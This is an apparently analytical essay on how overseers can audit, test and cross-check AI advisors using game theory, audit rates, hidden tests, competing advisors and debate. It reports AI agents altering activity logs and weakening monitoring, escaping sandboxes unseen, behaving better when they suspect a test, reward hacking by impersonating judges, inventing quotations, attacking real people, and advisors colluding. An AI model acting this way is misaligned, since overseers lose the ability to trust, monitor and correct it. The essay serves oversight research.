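An overseer who commits to a standard of proof must examine the evidence for every proposal. If she lacks the resources to do that, she can check a few messages at random and act on the rest without checking them. The audits then have to discourage lies in all the messages, including the ones she doesn't check.

Suppose an uncaught lie gains the advisor g and a caught one loses it L, both compared with honesty. The overseer audits each message with probability p, and an audit exposes a lie with probability d. She therefore catches a given lie with probability pd, and lying is worth

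(1 − pd)g − pdL

to the advisor on average. Honesty is worth 0, so the advisor has no reason to lie if

pd ≥ g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If audits expose every lie, a 10% audit rate is enough. If they expose half, she needs 20%. If they expose only one lie in 20, pd is at most 0.05 even when she audits everything, so no audit rate is enough. She would need better auditors or a penalty L of at least 19.

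Auditors can also condemn honest messages by mistake, so an overseer can audit too much even if audits use no resources. In APPROVAL, suppose approval is worth 1 to the advisor, the penalty is 9, and an audit exposes half of false "safe" claims but wrongly condemns a tenth of true ones. At an audit rate of 20%, lying about an unsafe change gains the advisor nothing, and honestly recommending a safe one is worth 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. If the overseer audited every claim, recommending a safe change would also be worth 0, and an advisor that cared only about its own payoff might stop recommending safe changes.

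### Why audits need a commitment

Once audits deter lying, the overseer expects each one to find nothing, so each looks like a waste. Suppose an audit lowers her payoff by 1, an uncaught lie lowers it by 50, and audits expose every lie. If she commits to auditing just over 10% of messages, the advisor never lies and her average loss is about 0.1 per message.

Without a commitment, the overseer audits only when it seems worthwhile at the time. If the advisor never lied, she would never audit, and then it would always lie. If it always lied, she would always audit, and then it would stop. In the only equilibrium, both randomize. She randomizes only if an audit prevents, on average, as much harm as it costs, which happens when 2% of messages are lies (0.02 × 50 = 1). The advisor randomizes only if she audits 10% of messages.

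| | Audit rate | Messages that are lies | Cost of audits per message | Harm from uncaught lies per message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With commitment | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Without commitment | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The audit rate is the same, but the overseer loses ten times as much. The advisor gains nothing from this, because lying benefits it exactly as much as honesty does.

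Heavier penalties don't help an overseer who hasn't committed to an audit rate. If the penalty L rises from 9 to 99, a committed overseer can cut her audit rate to 1% and her cost to 0.01 per message. An uncommitted overseer also audits 1% of messages, but she still loses 1.0 per message because the advisor still lies 2% of the time. The lying rate depends only on the overseer's costs.

### Which messages to audit

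The economic theory of costly checks began with Robert Townsend's 1979 paper. A lender can't see what a borrower's project has earned without paying for an inspection, and the borrower would like to report low earnings. All reports that don't lead to an inspection must require the same repayment, or the borrower would choose the report with the smallest one. The lender therefore sets a fixed repayment and inspects only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. If the repayment is 50, a borrower who earned 80 gains nothing by reporting 60, and the lender would inspect a report of 30. An ordinary loan works this way, with the inspection coming at bankruptcy.

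By the same reasoning, the overseer in APPROVAL should audit only claims that a change is safe, because the advisor never gains by calling a safe change unsafe. If the advisor is honest, it calls only 30% of proposed changes safe, so auditing a tenth of those claims means auditing 3% of proposals.

Townsend's lender inspects every borrower who defaults. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random inspections do better, and that people found honest by an inspection should be rewarded. If audits always work, a liar never collects this reward, so the overseer can make lying less attractive by shifting part of an honest advisor's payoff from unaudited claims to audited ones. For example, suppose an unaudited "safe" is worth 0.5 to the advisor instead of 1, while a "safe" that survives an audit is worth 10. With a penalty of 9, the overseer now needs to audit only one claim in 19.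 An advisor with a safe change still averages 1, as it would if she approved everything. In Mookherjee and Png's model, rewards are limited because the person reporting dislikes risk, and large, rare rewards make the payoff riskier.

In 2014, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied an overseer who can't fine anyone. She has one prize to give, several candidates want it, and she can check at a cost how much each deserves it. She does best by choosing a favorite and a threshold. The favorite gets the prize unchecked unless another candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold. In that case, she checks the candidate whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost, and awards them the prize if the claim is true. Spot checks wouldn't deter lying here, because a liar who had no chance of winning honestly has nothing to lose. L is therefore 0, and the deterrence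 condition requires pd to be 1.

Marina Halac and Pierre Yared (2020) added checks to the problem behind LEVEL. If the cost of a check is low enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. When the state is high enough, the advisor can ask for a check, and the overseer then makes the decision that is best for her. Adding this clause to the cap of 0.9 in LEVEL is worthwhile only if a check costs less than 0.01, because even in state 1 the cap is only 0.1 too low. The clause would be worth much more if rare emergencies called for decisions far above the cap.

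### What an AI advisor has to lose

Borrowers lose money when an inspection exposes them. It is less obvious what an AI system loses.

During training, the loss can be a low reward, and the developer controls both g and L. She could even give no reward for unaudited answers, so that lying gains the advisor nothing unless an auditor looks at the lie and misses it. If an answer that passes an audit earns r, lying then fails to pay when

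d ≥ r/(r + L).

The audit rate drops out of the condition and affects only how quickly the advisor learns. But with r = 1 and L = 9, a lie that auditors catch 5% of the time still raises the advisor's expected reward. The method also assumes that the advisor cares only about the reward.

After training, the main penalty is to stop using the advisor. Suppose the advisor in APPROVAL values each approval of a safe change at 1, and the overseer stops using it once she catches a lie. With 100 proposals left, being caught would lose it 30 in future approvals, so an overseer who audits perfectly needs to check only 3.2% of its claims. With ten left, she needs to check 25%. On the last proposal the advisor has no future approvals to lose and she has to check every claim, so she should avoid letting it know which proposal is the last. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen,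 2024) adds that a misaligned system may care less about failing a test if it expects a successor with similar preferences to replace it.

A single lie might also be worth more than any penalty. If g is 1,000 and L is still 9, pd has to exceed 99%, so auditors who catch nine lies in ten can't deter it even by checking every claim. The advisor may also escape the penalty if the lie gives it some control over the audits. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, although their written reasoning was still transparent in these cases. Random audits suit frequent decisions with limited stakes, but the overseer is better off checking every claim when one wrong approval could be disastrous.

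### Errors that auditors miss

The detection rate d depends on the type of lie. Suppose auditors expose 90% of crude lies and 5% of subtle ones, and the overseer has measured d mostly on crude ones. With g = 1 and L = 9, she might decide to audit 12% of messages. Crude lies would then have a negative expected value for the advisor, but a subtle lie would still have an expected value of 0.94. Training against these audits could then replace crude lies with subtle ones. She should set the audit rate for the type of lie that auditors are least likely to detect, although she also knows least about that type.

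The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this measurement problem with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. It tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss other cases. Such a test can make a monitor look too good if people and the monitor miss the same cases. An overseer could instead plant errors herself. If her auditors find 10 out of 20, their true detection rate for errors like those could plausibly be as low as 27%, so with g = 1 and L = 9 she should audit about 37% of messages to be safe.

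Detection may also get worse as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their technical report accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

In one experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The developer's safeguards were off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused.

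If 45% of attempts succeeded undetected, the monitor caught at most 55%. With g = 1 and L = 9, that would raise the necessary audit rate from 10% to at least 18%, which is still practical. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex steps. I expect bad advice to be harder to catch, though, because it can consist of one wrong sentence with no suspicious actions around it.

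Auditors who read a model's written reasoning also have less evidence to work with. GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

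### Spot checks between language models

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits on two agents running GPT-4.1. A Trader proposed financial trades, and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. About half of the trades were borderline, meaning within the limits by 8% or less. In one version, the Trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it added a short explanation and claims that a program could check, such as whether the trade was hedging or speculation and whether it was within the risk limit. Each setting ran for 1,000 episodes.

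With checkable claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Much of this difference follows from the experiment's rules, because the Risk Manager had instructions to reject borderline trades that came without such claims.

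Bańka and Chudziak also conclude that the threat of an audit deterred deception. They varied the Trader's gain from an approval and its loss from a failed audit, and kept the audit rate at 30%. The table adds the audit rate that the deterrence condition requires if audits expose every lie.

| Gain and loss | Audit rate needed | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
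| 2 and 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

Only the last setting meets the condition, yet bad approvals were rare in all three. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, they stayed below 1% even without audits, so something other than deterrence must have kept them rare. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to lie, or it may not have worked out that lying would benefit it.

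The results on audits that check fewer claims are also hard to interpret. The share of bad approvals was 0.6% when each audit checked one randomly chosen claim and 1.0% when it checked all four, so the two looked equally safe. But the single checks found nothing wrong in roughly 300 audits. When all four claims were checked, 26% of audits failed. If the Trader had reported the same way in both cases, at least 6.5% of the single checks, or about 20, should have failed. The experiment shows that checkable claims can help get good proposals approved, but it provides little evidence about whether spot checks would restrain an advisor that wanted to deceive.

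### Tests the advisor cannot recognize

Chen and colleagues ask how much an overseer can achieve if she can't punish an AI system and can only decide whether to use it. In their model, the AI is either aligned or misaligned, and she can test it before she deploys it. The AI performs a task well or badly, which for an advisor would mean advising honestly or dishonestly. If a misaligned advisor knows when it is being tested, it advises honestly until she deploys it and dishonestly afterwards, so she learns nothing from the tests.

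The overseer makes the tests look exactly like real use and either erases the advisor's memory after each one or runs identical copies of the advisor. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Because the advisor can't tell one occasion from another, it can only choose a single probability of being honest, which applies to all of them.

Suppose she deploys the advisor only if it is honest in all of N tests. In real use, a misaligned advisor gains 9 from being dishonest and loses 1 from being honest, and it gets 0 if she never deploys it. If it is honest with probability x each time, its expected payoff is

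xᴺ(9 − 10x).

This is highest at x = 0.9N/(N + 1).

| Tests | Honest each time | Passes every test | Passes and is then dishonest in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

The tests screen out most misaligned advisors. They also discipline the few that pass, which are honest in real use as often as in the tests. Adding tests makes a misaligned advisor honest more often, so each test is less likely to expose it, but it also creates more chances to expose it. The second effect is always larger, so adding tests always raises the overall chance of catching the advisor.

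This advisor will never be honest more than 90% of the time, because being deployed would then be worse for it than not being used. Whether the overseer should deploy it depends on her stakes. If honest advice gains her 0.1 and dishonest advice loses her 1, she needs it to be honest 91% of the time, so she should only screen. If honest advice gains her 0.5, two thirds is enough. She then does best to run a large number of tests and deploy any advisor that meets a threshold of just under 90% honest answers. A misaligned advisor will be honest just often enough to pass, and she gains about 0.35 from using it.

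That last policy works only if the overseer commits to it. An advisor that is honest 90% of the time is worth using whatever its test results, so without a commitment she would always deploy it, and an advisor that expected this would never be honest. Screening doesn't need a commitment. Chen and colleagues prove that with imperfect recall and enough tests, an overseer who makes no commitment can do about as well as if she knew which advisors were aligned, but no better. According to an abstract of later work, posted on OxTalks, an overseer who makes a commitment can do strictly better than that with a finite number of tests.

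An overseer who can't erase the advisor's memory can randomize the number of tests instead. Suppose she draws a number from 0 to 99, runs that many tests and deploys the advisor if it was honest in all of them. The misaligned advisor does best to be dishonest on the first occasion, which is a real deployment rather than a test only one time in 100. But when she draws 0, she has to deploy an advisor she has never tested. Chen and colleagues prove that without a commitment, such tests are useless to her.

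Hidden tests work only if the overseer can tell whether the advisor was honest in them, so they don't help with errors she can't recognize. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks may also be the hardest to simulate and grade. They add that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories could be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing agents in simulations works only if the agents cannot tell a simulation from the real world, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out. Current models at least suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

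Hidden tests could still work despite the 96% figure. If the model were just as suspicious in real use, it couldn't tell tests from real conversations, and the method depends on that uncertainty. But if the model is less suspicious in real use, its lack of suspicion is evidence that a conversation is real. For example, if tests and real conversations are equally common and the model suspects a test in only half of the real ones, a conversation it doesn't suspect has a 93% probability of being real.

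Chen and colleagues prove that some screening is still possible as long as every clue the advisor might see also turns up in some minimum share of tests. Suppose the advisor never suspects a test during real use, and also doesn't suspect one in 4% of tests. The misaligned advisor in the table can be honest whenever it suspects a test, but is honest at most 90% of the time otherwise. It therefore passes 100 tests with probability up to 67%, and 1,000 tests with probability below 2%. The overseer needs far more tests than before, and the method fails completely if some clue appears only in real use.

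A model that suspects it is being tested also may not act on that suspicion, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models feigning good behavior would be expected to do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

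A newer model behaved more like the advisor in Chen and colleagues' model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

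Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

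Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

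Chen and colleagues' advisor behaves well in case the overseer is testing it, because its goal is to be deployed. Mythos 5 seems to have treated the possibility of a test as permission to misbehave. Making tests and real use indistinguishable would still expose such a model during testing, but would not deter it from misbehaving in real use, and could encourage it to dismiss real harm as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real.

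## Consulting several advisors with different interests

If the overseer can't recognize bad advice even when she audits it, another advisor that knows the same facts but has different interests may point out the problem. She can therefore commit to hearing several advisors before she decides, and to a rule for combining their advice.

### Advisors that can expose each other

Suppose two advisors hold the signed report from the test harness that grades each change 1, 2, 3 or 4. One wants the widest possible release and the other wants the narrowest. If neither shows the report, the overseer chooses a release of 2.5. The first advisor therefore gains by showing a grade of 3 or 4, and the second gains by showing a 1 or 2, so the overseer learns every grade without having to interpret silence correctly. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) also showed that well-informed parties with opposed interests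 can lead even a naive decision-maker to the right decision in this way.

Reports may sometimes be missing, though. The table gives the overseer's average loss if each advisor has the report 90% of the time.

| Advisors | Sceptical overseer, reports missing independently | Sceptical overseer, reports missing together | Overseer who always responds to silence with 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that wants a wide release | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
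| Two that want a wide release | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Two with opposite aims | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Two advisors with the same aim do best if the overseer is sceptical and their reports go missing independently. At least one of them then has the report 99% of the time, so silence nearly always means a 1. But if the same fault hides the report from both, the extra advisor adds nothing. Opposed advisors are the safer choice for an overseer who doesn't know why reports go missing or doubts her own scepticism.

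### Two advisors who can prove nothing

With cheap talk, it also matters whether the advisors hear each other. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study an overseer who consults two fully informed experts in turn, and prove that no equilibrium reveals the state completely. If both experts are biased in the same direction, she never gains by consulting the second. If they are biased in opposite directions, she gains by consulting both, although the paper's 1999 version adds that a "cabinet of extremists" is worthless. Letting opposed experts rebut each other can reveal the state completely.

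The result for advisors with the same bias depends on the order of play. Suppose two advisors in LEVEL both have a bias of 0.1, and the overseer commits to adopting the lower of their reports. If they report privately and one reports the true state θ, the other can't raise the decision by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, and the overseer loses nothing. If one hears the other's report before speaking, the two can settle on θ + 0.1, and she loses 0.01. Even when they report privately, both reporting θ + 0.1 is also an equilibrium, and both advisors prefer it to honesty.

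With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, the overseer can commit to averaging the numbers the two advisors report. Each advisor exaggerates to offset the other until one reaches the end of the scale. In state 0.8, for example, one reports 1 and the other reports 0.4, so she picks 0.7. Her decision is 0.1 too low in states above 0.6 and 0.1 too high in states below 0.4. In states between 0.4 and 0.6, she picks 0.5. Her average loss is 0.0087, the same as with one advisor and the best cap, but unlike setting the best cap, averaging doesn't require her to know how large the biases are.

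If a decision has several dimensions, even large biases may do no harm. Suppose the overseer has to set both the strictness of a filter and the width of a release. One advisor wants a stricter filter than she does but agrees with her about the release. The other wants a wider release but agrees with her about the filter. She can ask the first advisor only about the release and the second only about the filter, and both will tell the truth.

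Marco Battaglini generalized this in 2002. An advisor has no reason to lie about anything perpendicular to the direction of their bias. Two advisors can therefore reveal a two-dimensional state, however large their biases, unless those biases lie along the same line. The overseer must know both directions. Battaglini also assumes that the advisors know the state exactly and that it can take any value, however extreme.

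### Competing to be the one she listens to

In APPROVAL, a lone advisor that designs the tests can get 60% of changes approved. This changes when an opponent wants every change rejected and both advisors can run further tests with public results. If the overseer is about to approve a change that is 50% likely to be safe, the opponent gains by running a decisive test, because half of such changes will then be rejected. If she is about to reject a change that might be safe, the first advisor gains by running a decisive test, because some of those changes will then be approved. Testing stops only when no doubt remains, so the overseer scores 1 instead of 0.7.

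Opposition this complete is rare. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), Gentzkow and Kamenica showed more generally in 2017 that adding advisors cannot reduce the information an overseer gets if she sees every result. Li and Norman found in 2018 that this conclusion fails if any of its assumptions is violated. Even where it holds, the overseer may not learn everything.

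Gradwohl and colleagues find that a policymaker with two advisors can do better by choosing one to hear than by hearing both. In their example, a policy is good with probability 0.5, and the policymaker scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Both experts know whether the policy is good. Each wants the right decision with a small probability, such as 0.1, and otherwise wants the policy adopted regardless. If only one expert is available, the policymaker averages 0.55. If she hears both, in one equilibrium she averages only about 0.60, because both are usually biased and recommend adoption. But if the experts commit to how they will report and she then picks one to hear, she scores 1 in every equilibrium.

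Undercutting produces this result. Suppose the expert she would pick plans to leave something out. The rival can promise the same report with slightly more detail, added only in cases where the rival agrees with her. She then prefers the rival, and the rival prefers the new outcome too. This continues until the experts have promised to reveal everything. If both experts are certain to be biased in the same way, neither has a reason to undercut the other, and her score can fall to 0.5. The result also requires binding promises that she can compare.

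### When the advisors' aims surround the overseer's

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, replace the chance that some advisor is aligned with a condition on the whole group. Let u(a, y) be the overseer's payoff from decision a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of advisor i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

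|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every decision and state. So a weighted average of the advisors' aims has to match hers to within ε, even if no single advisor comes close. In one of their examples, each medical AI wants good treatment but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors one, the favoritism cancels out in the average.

In LEVEL, the condition holds exactly when the advisors' biases lie on both sides of zero. For example, biases of 0.1 and −0.05 cancel with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If every bias is positive, no set of weights makes them cancel, however many advisors there are.

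Each advisor commits to a way of conducting conversations, much as a developer fixes a model's weights before release. Collina and colleagues prove three main results about the equilibria:

- If a perfectly aligned advisor could teach the overseer her best decision, she gets within 2ε of what that advisor would give her.
- If an aligned advisor could teach her only roughly how good each decision is, she can still do nearly as well. She has to report her beliefs honestly in every round and choose at random, with better-looking decisions more likely. The proof also requires that what she knows and what the advisors know overlap rather than complete each other.
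- If she evaluates all the advisors and then uses only the best one, she gets within 2ε of what an aligned advisor would give her, with no assumption about who knows what.

The proof of the first result is short. Any advisor could switch to the aligned advisor's way of answering, and the overseer would make the same decisions whichever advisor switched. In equilibrium, no advisor gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. Up to a constant, that average is within ε of the overseer's payoff, so the switch can't improve her payoff by more than 2ε.

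These guarantees can be weak in practice. In APPROVAL, the overseer scores 0.7 alone and 1 with perfect advice, so a guarantee of 1 − 2ε is useful only if ε is below 0.15. The bound for the overseer who chooses at random is far weaker. With two possible decisions and ε = 0, it takes on the order of 10²³ rounds to guarantee that she loses at most a quarter of the payoff scale. Real conversations might do much better than this worst case, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

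To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under different prompts. One prompt stood in for the human, and 100 rewordings of it stood in for misaligned advisors. The best weighted combination of the 100 advisors had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single advisor. For movie ratings by real people, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. A simple average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single advisor.

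These experiments measure average error, while the theorems require the match to hold for every decision and state. A group of advisors could match the overseer well on most questions and still share a dangerous preference on a few. The theorems apply even if no one knows the weights, but someone would need to estimate them to check whether the condition holds.

The researchers also computed equilibria of the game in which the overseer picks one advisor, with up to six advisors and three to nine decisions. The overseer always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and in most cases adding a second advisor helped her considerably. Collina and colleagues call the experiments simple and stylized. No language models competed in them, so it is still unknown whether real developers or models would reach such an equilibrium. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under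 Competition* (2026), extends the analysis to many users with different aims.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate deliberately gives the advisors opposite aims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who may know much less than the systems do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

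The experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts a finding from that period that stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

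More recent results with human judges favor debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But the debate group started well below chance, and with only about 100 people per experiment, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be luck.

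AI judges benefited less reliably in the same study. When they were not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees. On three of five pairs of models, the judge distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better than under consultancy, by 7 to 16 points on a standard accuracy measure. On those pairs, the critic recognized wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections. On the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge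 checked less once a critic had spoken. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the share of correct verdicts that showed signs of checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisors work through their disagreements together instead. This improved on debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse for two stronger judges.

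Training can give a single model opposing interests by rewarding it for different goals in different roles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. When the same model also learned to play a critic rewarded for defeating the solver, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers, but accuracy held up as training continued.

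The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. Even when the verdict is honest, debaters can steer the overseer by choosing which true statements to make.

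### Shared errors

Several advisors help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three advisors wrongly calls 10% of unsafe changes safe. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of unsafe changes get past all three. If 5% of unsafe changes fool every advisor and the rest of their errors are independent, about 5% get past all three, fifty times as many. Adding advisors who are fooled by the same changes barely reduces this figure.

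Models trained on similar data, or on one another's outputs, could easily share such blind spots. Giving the models opposite rewards doesn't remove the blind spots, because a critic can't point out an error it doesn't see. Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy on the coding problems still performed worse than debate after a second consultant was added. They concluded that the second consultant supplied more advocacy but no independent check.

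Carro and colleagues saw a related problem among AI judges who discussed a debate before voting. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. With different models on the panel, these figures were 19% and 26%. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% if the models were different, but not if they were copies. Human judges did best, at 65% accuracy, when they voted without discussion and their votes were weighted by confidence.

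A shared bias in the advisors' aims similarly undermines the theorems' guarantees. Collina and colleagues prove that a large group will probably meet their condition if each advisor's aims equal the overseer's plus independent random error. With two decisions and two states, about 254 advisors are enough to keep ε at or below 0.1 with 95% probability. But if training pushes every model towards, say, approving changes too readily, the average of their aims converges on the wrong aims as more models are added.

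### Collusion

In an equilibrium, no advisor can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several may still gain by changing theirs together. In the policy example, competition cuts a biased expert's chance of getting its way from nearly 1 to 0.5, so two biased experts would gain a lot by agreeing not to compete. The guarantees of Collina and colleagues have the same gap, because their proofs cover only one advisor switching at a time.

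Directly opposed advisors have less to agree on, but they can trade favors if they care about different decisions. One might keep quiet about security flaws if the other keeps quiet about wasted computing time. Questioning the advisors separately or choosing models from different developers makes such trades harder, but neither precaution is certain to work. Even when questioned separately, two copies of a model might settle on the same story, since each can predict what the other will say.

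### What the extra advice takes

In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge had to read up to 600 words per question, which takes about two and a half minutes. Having several people vote multiplies that time by the number of voters. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable, so an overseer can often stop after one answer and one critique.

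Debate also makes training slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Giving the critic its own weights, so that the two roles didn't interfere with each other's learning, would have doubled the memory needed.

Picking one advisor after a trial period takes the least effort per decision, because the overseer compares the advisors once and then consults only the winner. She has to repeat the comparison whenever a developer changes a model. She also has to keep the others available, since the winner has less reason to be informative if she can't replace it.

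## Keeping the commitment under persuasion and after a good record

Suppose the overseer approves a change only if it has been proven safe. The advisor reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the live system. It has written a fix, but proving the fix safe would take three days. The advisor's explanation is clear and fits the logs, and the overseer thinks the fix is 95% likely to be safe, but her rule requires her to reject it without a proof.

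She may well be right about the fix. Suppose one proposal in 200 is a real emergency of this kind. As long as the advisor expects her to reject everything unproved, it gains nothing by inventing emergencies, so the ones it reports are probably real. But she can believe these reports only because she refuses to act on them. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best rule to adopt beforehand is not the best one to follow once the situation arises, as with the houses on the flood plain.

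The argument for holding firm is that an advisor will design messages to win exceptions from an overseer known to make them. If the advisor wants every change approved, it will claim an emergency for each unsafe change, and 70% of the proposals in APPROVAL are unsafe. Only one in 141 reported emergencies would then be real, and the false ones would come with equally clear explanations.

The argument against keeping the rule is that she wrote it before she knew about this flaw. If missing a real emergency does more than 140 times as much harm as a wrong approval, she would do better to approve every reported emergency, even though so many are false.

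She can also ration exceptions, for example by allowing one per 200 proposals. An advisor that wants approvals uses it on the first unsafe change, so she makes one wrong approval instead of 140. An honest advisor saves it for a real emergency, and at least one occurs in 63% of 200-proposal periods. If she thinks the two kinds of advisor are equally likely, the exception is worthwhile once a missed emergency is about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong approval. Better still, she can prepare a response that doesn't rely on the advisor's fix, such as taking the system offline until the proof is ready.

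A perfectly rational overseer needs no commitment against a purely hostile advisor, but a real overseer may misjudge the advisor's messages, especially if the advisor is persuasive.

### Ways to bind oneself

*Credibility*, a set of course notes on a chapter by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, lists ways to make a threat or promise believable, including cutting off communication, burning bridges and using agents with a fixed mandate. An overseer of an AI system has similar options.

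She can automate the rule, so that the release system rejects any change without a valid proof and has no override. Then she can't give in at the last moment, however good the argument is. But the software will apply the rule just as strictly in cases nobody foresaw, and anyone who can edit the software can change the rule. An advisor that helps maintain the software might be able to approve its own changes.

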